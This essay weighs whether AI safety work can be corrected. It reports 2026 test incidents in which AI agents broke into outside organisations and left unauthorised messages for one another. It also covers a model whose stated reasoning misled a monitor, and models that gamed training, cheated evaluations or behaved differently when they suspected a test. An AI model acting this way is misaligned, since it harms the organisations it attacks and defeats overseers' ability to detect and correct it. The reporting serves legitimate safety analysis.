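People in AI safety have found some of their mistakes. In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI systems had attacked outsiders during safety tests, and researchers can often tell within an hour whether a training method has made a small model worse. It has been much harder to find out whether the field's largest strategic choices raised or lowered the risk from AI. People in the field have nothing like the yearly count of emissions, and according to the argument built on Kaufman's talk, they will therefore rarely learn in time that their work has done harm.

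### Safety tests that attacked real organisations

Before AI companies release a model, they check whether it could help someone break into computer systems. They give it a mock network containing a hidden piece of text and see whether it can retrieve the text. They usually switch off the safeguards used in the customer version to find out the most the model can do. If the model attacks a real organisation during the test, the test has caused the kind of harm it was designed to prevent.

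According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) started leaving messages for one another on 12 May 2026, in an OpenAI training run where each should have worked alone. Two weeks later, one of them reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May, but the people handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests. On 10 July, agents looking for answers to a test began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

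Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

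Detection came about ten days after the intrusion began, but eight weeks after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

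Anthropic began reviewing its old tests only after OpenAI's announcement. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

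The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained that it had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. This seems fair. Anthropic began its search because of a rival's disclosure, which came after one victim, Hugging Face, had caught the intruders itself. If Hugging Face's security staff had been less alert, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

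The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a July test. The institute and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model tried to attack a real software project and failed. When Anthropic reran the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Kumari also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark. METR (2026),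 a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders in an initial check of its own evaluations.

Both companies responded quickly once they knew. OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible and paused some training of models meant for release, for two weeks according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By the end of August the tests had resumed under stricter rules, though some training tasks were still on hold. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These responses were much faster than WHO's five-year change to its advice on rapid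 fluids, but an AI company can switch off its own test without having to persuade doctors around the world.

The known damage was small, and the tests were meant to show which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about what its agents can do. If companies respond by containing their next models better, the incident may have reduced the total risk from AI. But it clearly harmed Hugging Face, and people could detect that harm without knowing whether the total risk fell.

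### Why the models did it

The companies could easily show that their models were responsible because they had transcripts of what the models did, but explaining why the models did it was harder. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they apparently mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

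Anthropic revised this explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence to see how the models would respond, which no doctor can do with a patient. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when the researchers made it clearer that it was not, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

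The same excuse also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. In a test on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to a training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle, and one without them. Anthropic released the version without these tasks, which staff found more useful. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. A health trial that is too small can miss a modest harm in the same way.

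Later experiments suggested that leaving out these tasks was a mistake. Researchers scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Halfway through training, the median score was 6. The released model scored 4, but a copy trained with a wider range of such tasks scored 2. Anthropic still could not find a single root cause for the behaviour, and it admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal anything this serious.

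Outside investigators have had less chance to look for causes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day visit to OpenAI by two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It reports that about 1,200 agents were using the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week (Fortune, 2026), more than a month after an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' messages.

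METR thinks a full investigation should also examine which training caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week investigation, which METR can extend with Anthropic's consent and which includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 16 October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers had received the same level of access as employees.

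Some failures have no victim who might notice them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter that is switched off can do harm if people take risks because they think it is working, though it does not itself backfire. The failure took eleven months to correct, longer than any of the known intrusions went unnoticed.

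### Finding faults while a model is in training

Companies can catch some mistakes much sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. For example, it addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks, which undid the harm more completely than most health programmes can.

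By that spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training too long.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much researchers can achieve with feedback this fast. They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed training methods. The agents trained the small model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on three to five public tests, and repeated the process for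 up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model's score rises from 40% to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, a share of 75%. A negative share means the fault got worse, so researchers would learn within the hour if a method directly backfired. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving the model only on the easy tests.

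The researchers also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports an average improvement of 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

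The agents also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans proposed methods. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was.

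A monitor also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from this cheating, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might manipulate the tests.

In a last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Fixing one fault can worsen another, so the researchers rejected any method that made a fault significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the researchers judged Sonnet 5's methods by the same score it had been trying to improve, so the two models may differ by more than seven percentage points.

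Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, but the limits on what anyone can test are more important. The study covers only faults that people have already described and know how to measure. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive further training, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the three areas they measured. The paper's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was less accurate than the new one. Chen and colleagues also worry that faults which appear only after days of work will be much slower to study, and that AI capabilities could therefore advance faster than researchers can make the systems safe.

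### When a good score does not mean a safer model

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of evaluation.

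The researchers could not rule out that part of this improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware of it.

A hypothetical model shows how far this could mislead people. Suppose it breaks rules 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of tests, it will break rules in about 13% of all tests. If training teaches it to recognise 95%, that figure will fall to about 2%, and the researchers would record a large success even though the model still breaks rules 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real.

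The 2026 incidents suggest that the error can also go the other way. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse when it thought it was in a simulation, whereas Apollo's models behaved better when they suspected a test. Researchers can't correct a test score for a model's suspicion unless they know which effect it had. A model that calls a simulation fake is also right, so it is hard to know how it would act if the situation were real.

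Another fault of some safety tests is that they mostly measure how capable a model is. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single score for each model, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on tests used to measure safety. The correlation was high for many of these tests, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore build a bigger model without working on safety and still report that safety had improved.

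These tests can still measure something useful, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements. But the improvement would have come without any safety work, so it is poor evidence that the work helped. In 2025, Ren and another group of colleagues published MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge. It records what a model says is true under neutral conditions, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not generally more honest. Chen's team cites MASK as a public test of deception. The team's own study also largely avoids confusing capability with safety, because it compares trained and untrained copies of the same model, and half an hour of training is unlikely to make a small model much more capable in general.

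Technical researchers can therefore discover fairly quickly that a method makes a known fault worse, and they have found some of the ways their tests give misleading results. But Karnofsky's claim that researchers will know if their methods work is too optimistic for any fault that appears only when a model does not detect that it is being tested.

### Whether training on human ratings sped up AI

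Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that may have made AI more dangerous. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017. They hoped it would help people give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. It also made better products. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

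OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which it released that November. ChatGPT attracted enormous public interest, and within two months Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI. These events are public, and a chatbot that followed instructions badly would probably have been less popular. The possible side effect became obvious about five years after the 2017 paper, when it was too late to withdraw the method.

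Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He thought that RLHF had made little difference to companies' profits by then, since training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well. He argued that as the method became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. Holding it back, he thought, might only have delayed people noticing what models could do and made later progress more sudden. He also thought that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could work on its failures, though he did not claim that all work on RLHF was good.

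Christiano's argument about imitation is the easiest to test. Researchers can train one copy of a model by imitation and another with RLHF, then ask people which they prefer. But a modest difference in quality might have decided whether ChatGPT became a sensation, and researchers can't test how the public would have received a version without RLHF in 2022. Christiano also had an obvious stake in the answer, though he knew the technical history better than most of his critics.

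Even if everyone agreed that RLHF had brought the AI boom forward by a year, they would not know whether that was bad. Safety researchers would have a year less before the most dangerous systems arrived, but they would have had useful models to study a year earlier, and governments might have started paying attention sooner. ChatGPT's success is evidence for both the lost time and these benefits. Nine years after the 2017 paper, people can describe in detail the harm it may have done, but they can't show that it did more harm than good.

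### Founding companies and promising to pause

Schmied lists safety advocates' part in founding AI companies among the ways AI safety work could backfire. Some of this history is well documented. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had hoped for almost the opposite.

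OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit everyone, and they started the organization partly out of concern about safety. In 2021, several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Both companies now compete to build the most capable models.

Judging whether this was a mistake requires knowing who would have led the field otherwise. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly with less competition, or another company with no interest in safety might have taken OpenAI's place. Supporters and critics can agree on Anthropic's record since then, because it fits both views. Anthropic paid for research like the study by Chen's team and published unflattering reports about its own models, but those models broke into other organisations, and competition from Anthropic may have made its rivals hurry.

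Founders also can't easily reverse such a decision. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, partly so that it could act if the company went wrong. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right, its formal power to correct the company proved much weaker than it had looked.

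Promises to pause were another attempt to make AI development correctable. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Supporters hoped that such promises would spread, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published related policies within eight months. A new version of Anthropic's policy, without the pledge, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

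The promise had lasted about two and a half years. Because the policy was public, people who had relied on the promise quickly learned that it was gone and could see that the main reason was competition. The promise may still have been worth making. It gave other companies something to copy, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. But it may instead have persuaded officials that companies could regulate themselves, and so delayed stricter laws. It is hard to know whether the promise helped, because there is no comparison country in which the companies promised nothing.

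Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training because of the incidents. This shows that a company can pause without a standing promise, though this pause was short and covered only part of Anthropic's work. Even a longer pause might not reduce the risk. If a careful developer and a careless rival both stop for three months, safety researchers gain that time, but if only the careful developer stops, the rival may be the first to build something dangerous. Outsiders can measure how long a pause lasts, but they would have to guess what the rival would have done.

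### How much the next few years could settle

Better evidence might eventually narrow disagreement about the size of the risk, even if it can't show what caused the risk to change. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 0.12%.

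The participants spent weeks discussing each other's reasons, and neither side moved much. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to computers without permission, which is a step toward those abilities, but even a far clearer demonstration would have left most of the disagreement unresolved.

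The two groups agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon things could go wrong. The study was small, its participants may not represent everyone who holds these views, and they were guessing how much a piece of news would change their minds.

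In 2025 the institute checked whether people with more accurate short-term forecasts took a particular side. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed predictions that experts and skilled forecasters had made in 2022. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the forecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

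The skilled forecasters, who were generally less worried about extinction, were further off about the speed of progress than the more worried group. But across all the questions that had answers by then, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. A funder deciding whose judgement to follow on AI safety strategy can check people's records, but so far neither side has the better overall record.

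## Whether correctability or uncertainty separates the causes

A donor who can't tell whose forecasts about AI to trust might prefer health or climate work, where people at least find some of their mistakes. The donor may believe that health and climate projects are less likely to do harm, or that people can stop the harmful ones sooner. A simple model helps to separate these two beliefs. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any cause.

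### A programme that may do harm

Suppose a programme runs for N years. With probability p it does harm h every year, and otherwise it does good b every year. If nobody ever corrects it, its expected value is

N[(1 − p)b − ph]

If people always recognise a harmful programme and stop it after T years, its expected value is

(1 − p)bN − phT

A hypothetical 20-year programme has a 40% chance of doing harm. It adds one unit of value each year if it helps and subtracts one if it harms. Without correction, its expected value is 4 units, which is 12 units of expected good minus 8 of expected harm. If people stop harmful programmes after three years, the expected harm falls to 1.2 units and the expected value rises to 10.8.

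Correction therefore adds ph(N − T), or 6.8 units. If p were zero, it would add nothing, because there would be no harm to correct. So correctability matters only because people are uncertain, and it doesn't replace good judgement about what to start. In this example, being able to stop harm after three years is worth as much as lowering the chance of harm from 40% to 23% in a programme that nobody could correct. Either change would make the programme worth 10.8 units.

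Correctability and uncertainty are hard to separate in practice, because past corrections reduce present uncertainty. Suppose a health ministry starts many programmes that each have a 40% chance of doing harm, then finds and drops half of the harmful ones. Only 25% of the surviving programmes are harmful. If another country copies a survivor under similar conditions and never checks it, that programme is worth 10 units, compared with 4 for an untested one. A charity that hands out bed nets today has this advantage because it can rely on old trials. Someone planning an AI campaign can't copy the campaigns that reduced the risk, because nobody knows which ones did.

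Even in health, people don't always find the harm. If they find it only half the time, the original programme's value falls from 10.8 to 7.4. Officials may also stop good programmes, for instance after a bad year that had some other cause. If they also wrongly stop a tenth of the good ones at year three, the value falls further, to 6.38.

A slow response lowers the value less here than a missed harm does. If officials catch every harmful programme but take five more years to act, about as long as WHO took to act on rapid fluids, the value is 8.8. If they take the full 20 years to discover the harm, roughly as happened with the tube wells in Bangladesh, the value is 4, the same as if nobody had looked.

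Timing also matters because stopping a programme cannot prevent harm that has already happened. If all 20 units of harm come at the start, even perfect detection leaves the value at 4. Dengvaxia was partly like this, because nobody could undo a vaccination. A mistake in AI safety work that led to human extinction would be the extreme case.

Monitoring also can't correct an effect that nobody measures. Suppose the programme has such an effect, worth u units a year, perhaps through politics or population growth. If officials stop visibly harmful programmes after three years, the average programme runs for 13.2 years, so the total expected value is 10.8 + 13.2u. If u is −1, the total is −2.4, although the officials see nothing wrong. If u is +2, stopping the visibly harmful programmes is a mistake, because each does more good than harm. People who are clueless in the philosophers' sense don't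 know whether u is positive or negative.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar problem in decisions about land. They showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk, because an irreversible decision stops people from using anything they learn later.

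The benefit of waiting for that information is now known as quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. Suppose, with invented figures, that farming is worth 50 units now and 100 later. The standing forest is worth 20 now and will later be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability, depending on what scientists find there. Clearing the forest at once brings 150 units. Preserving it forever brings 130 on average, so a government that had to choose between the two today would clear it. But if the government waits, it can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not. That brings 20 + ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 = 170 units on average, 20 more than clearing it at once.

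Irreversible actions can still be worth taking. If farming were worth 90 units now instead of 50, clearing the forest at once would bring 190 units, more than waiting would. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original paper made the same point. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and people should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual.

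People also gain nothing by waiting if they never learn anything. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, notes that if people can't find out that a decision was mistaken, the prospect of learning should not affect it. This is a problem for the advice that AI safety funders should keep their options open whenever they are unsure. If a foundation will know no more about the effects of a testing law in five years than it knows today, it gains no information by waiting and may lose five years of benefit.

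Some information only comes from acting. An oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil under the seabed, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that the argument for some development is stronger in such cases. But they think such cases are unusual among environmental questions. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants, for example, without cutting the forest down.

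Whether to start or wait depends largely on when the harm occurs. Suppose outside researchers could find out within three years whether the 20-year programme would do harm. Waiting for their answer, then running the programme for the remaining 17 years only if it is good, is worth 10.2 units. Starting at once and stopping after three years if it proves harmful is worth slightly more, at 10.8. But if all the harm comes at the start, starting at once is worth only 4, while waiting is still worth 10.2.

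A small trial can get most of the benefit of waiting even when nobody can learn without acting. If the programme first runs for three years at a tenth of its size, the sudden harm is 2 units instead of 20. If the trial reliably shows whether the programme is harmful, the expected value is about 9.6. This is a good reason to prefer ideas that people can try in a few villages first. A legislature can't scale down a law in the same way, but one American state can pass it first, and the others may learn from the result.

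### Easy to change before anyone knows why

A small trial works only if its results arrive before the programme becomes too big to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that evidence of a new technology's harms often arrives too late. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, other technologies had come to depend on cars, so changing cars meant changing those technologies too.

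Health and climate programmes can have the same problem, as the tube wells and the HFC-23 credits did, and so can AI safety methods such as training on human ratings.

Collingridge thought people should stop trying to predict a technology's effects and make decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover the mistakes in such decisions quickly and cheaply, and the consequences are small and easy to eliminate. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he preferred many small units to a few large ones and distrusted projects that took a long time to build, needed a lot of capital or relied on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also thought competitors tend to concentrate on improving the technology they already share instead of looking for alternatives.

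By these tests, advanced AI is already difficult to control, because it depends on very expensive data centres and on companies that compete fiercely. Most AI safety projects are far easier to stop, but stopping one does not undo its effects on the technology or on the politics around AI.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and people need some ability to predict before they can decide how much of it to buy. In the model, it is worth paying up to 6.8 units for correction if the chance of harm is 40%, but only up to 0.17 units if the chance is 1%. Somebody who can't predict anything has no way to choose between those budgets. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a faster but less flexible approach may be better. He suggests making sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options people pursue are easy to correct. This seems more useful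 to a funder than Collingridge's original advice, because a funder can support several projects at once.

### Weighing correctability against stakes

The argument built on Kaufman's talk is right that if two projects have the same stakes and the same chance of doing harm, a donor should choose the one that people can correct. In the model, the correctable project is worth 10.8 units instead of 4, and it also leaves evidence that helps the next donor.

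But the stakes are rarely the same. If the project that nobody can correct has 2.7 times as much at stake, with the same 40% chance of harm, it is worth as much as the correctable one. Neglect can increase its value further, because the first people to work on a problem often find the best opportunities. Someone who believes that AI could kill billions of people, and that few are trying to prevent it, will think a factor of 2.7 is easy to reach.

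The required factor grows quickly as the odds get closer to even. With a 49% chance of harm, an uncorrectable project needs 27 times the stakes to match the correctable one, and at 50% no factor is large enough. If the correctable programme's own chance of harm is 10%, which may still be too pessimistic for bed nets, it is worth 17.7 units and the factor needed at 49% rises to 44. On Karnofsky's estimate that AI safety projects are barely more likely to help than to harm, the answer therefore depends on a percentage point or two that nobody can measure. A donor needs a specific reason to think that a project will help, such as a method that has passed good tests or a policy that avoids the known routes to harm.

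The losses from waiting can also be a reason to act on weak evidence. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often loses some of the benefit and sometimes loses the opportunity. If a legislature will consider AI testing only this year, the foundation can't wait three years for better evidence and then get the same law.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a particular problem with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Preventing such a loss of control might require years of research and preparation. If AI progresses very fast and systems commonly hide their real aims, people who wait until the danger is clear may not have those years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or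 leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends handling most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then adding safeguards that fit the problems found. It warns that premature rules often reduce benefits more than they reduce harm. But it accepts that this approach is inadequate for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, which need precautions in advance. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in avoiding early regulation, but its distinction between these risks is reasonable, and it matches the difference in the model between harm that builds up and harm that comes all at once.

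Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that a government that delays climate policy avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't undo. *Option value, an introductory guide* mentions that effective altruists have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. Extinction would remove every later option, so the economics of irreversibility can support AI safety work as well as caution about it. But this argument only works for projects that lower the risk. If the invented testing law made a catastrophe more likely, the foundation's money would have put those options at risk.

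### Making AI safety work easier to correct

Funders can pay for a project in stages so that they can stop partway. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about how companies adopt AI, cites three conditions that make this option valuable: the funder has a credible right to stop, the possible loss is limited, and a real decision remains to be made later. OpenAI's board did not meet the first condition in 2023, because it had the formal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

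The British government's research agency ARIA met these conditions better in its Safeguarded AI programme. It first paid a handful of teams to write proposals, and ARIA (2025) then invited applications for an £18 million grant to one organisation, which would run a whole area of the research. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. Eight weeks later, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its general tools instead, because the most advanced AI systems had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the area the grant would have funded as cancelled, and the cancellation apparently came before ARIA had committed the money.

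ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes quarterly funding rounds starting in September 2026 and lets the agency make no awards in a round, pause the call or close it early.

ARIA was responding to public news about AI, not to evidence that its own work was doing harm. Staged funding lets people act on evidence but doesn't produce any. If the funder of the 20-year programme can stop it at year three but would recognise harm only 5% of the time, the value rises only from 4 to 4.34.

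Funders and researchers can also make their work more correctable by writing down in advance what would count as failure. The foundation behind the testing law could agree to stop funding the campaign if, after two years, all of the bill's sponsors came from one party. That would give early warning of one route to harm, though it would not show whether the law made anyone safer. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did something similar when they cut back a line of research after their prediction about it failed.

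A bad criterion for stopping programmes can be worse than none. Suppose a rule stops a tenth of the harmful programmes and a tenth of the good ones. It doesn't help the funder distinguish between them, and it lowers the value from 4 units to 3.66 because most of the programmes it stops were doing good. Opponents of a campaign might also learn the criterion and try to trigger it. Someone also has to enforce the criterion. Anthropic published the conditions under which it would pause training, and later changed them itself.

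Reversible policies have a similar weakness. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order was easy to reverse, but nobody had shown that it did more harm than good, so revoking it was not a correction in the relevant sense. Making laws expire after five years unless legislators renew them would have the same problem. It would limit the damage from a bad law, but it would also let a good one lapse because of an unrelated political quarrel.

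Campaigners can also avoid steps that are much easier to take than to undo. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) gives the example of a movement that allies itself with a political party. It argues that if there is always some chance of taking such a step, a movement that lasts long enough will almost certainly take it. At 5% a year, the chance reaches 64% after 20 years. So a group that wants to keep the support of both parties probably needs an explicit rule against allying with either. Other groups have to follow the rule too, because a single group's alliance could make the whole issue partisan.

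Governments might make AI development easier to correct by slowing it down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, but can never shrink it. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it may expand too fast. The paper proves that when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, society gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator has no reason to object if the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, because slowing down keeps open the option of stopping if bad news comes later.

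The proof covers one company and a regulator that can enforce its cap, but not a rival in another country that ignores the cap, which is the main worry about pausing AI development. Like the forest example, the proof also depends on people learning something over time.

For that reason, rules that produce evidence may be the most promising place to start. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and proposes 15 goals for doing so. It warns that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that careful policy can speed up the research that later policy needs.

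Such rules would help with incidents like those of 2026. Anthropic searched its old tests only because a rival had disclosed an attack, and a duty to look for and report intrusions would make such searches routine. If a reporting rule proved useless, a government could drop it without losing much. Officials would learn from the reports which systems had escaped their tests and how quickly companies had noticed. The reports would be much less help to a funder trying to find out whether 20 years of campaigning had made a catastrophe less likely.
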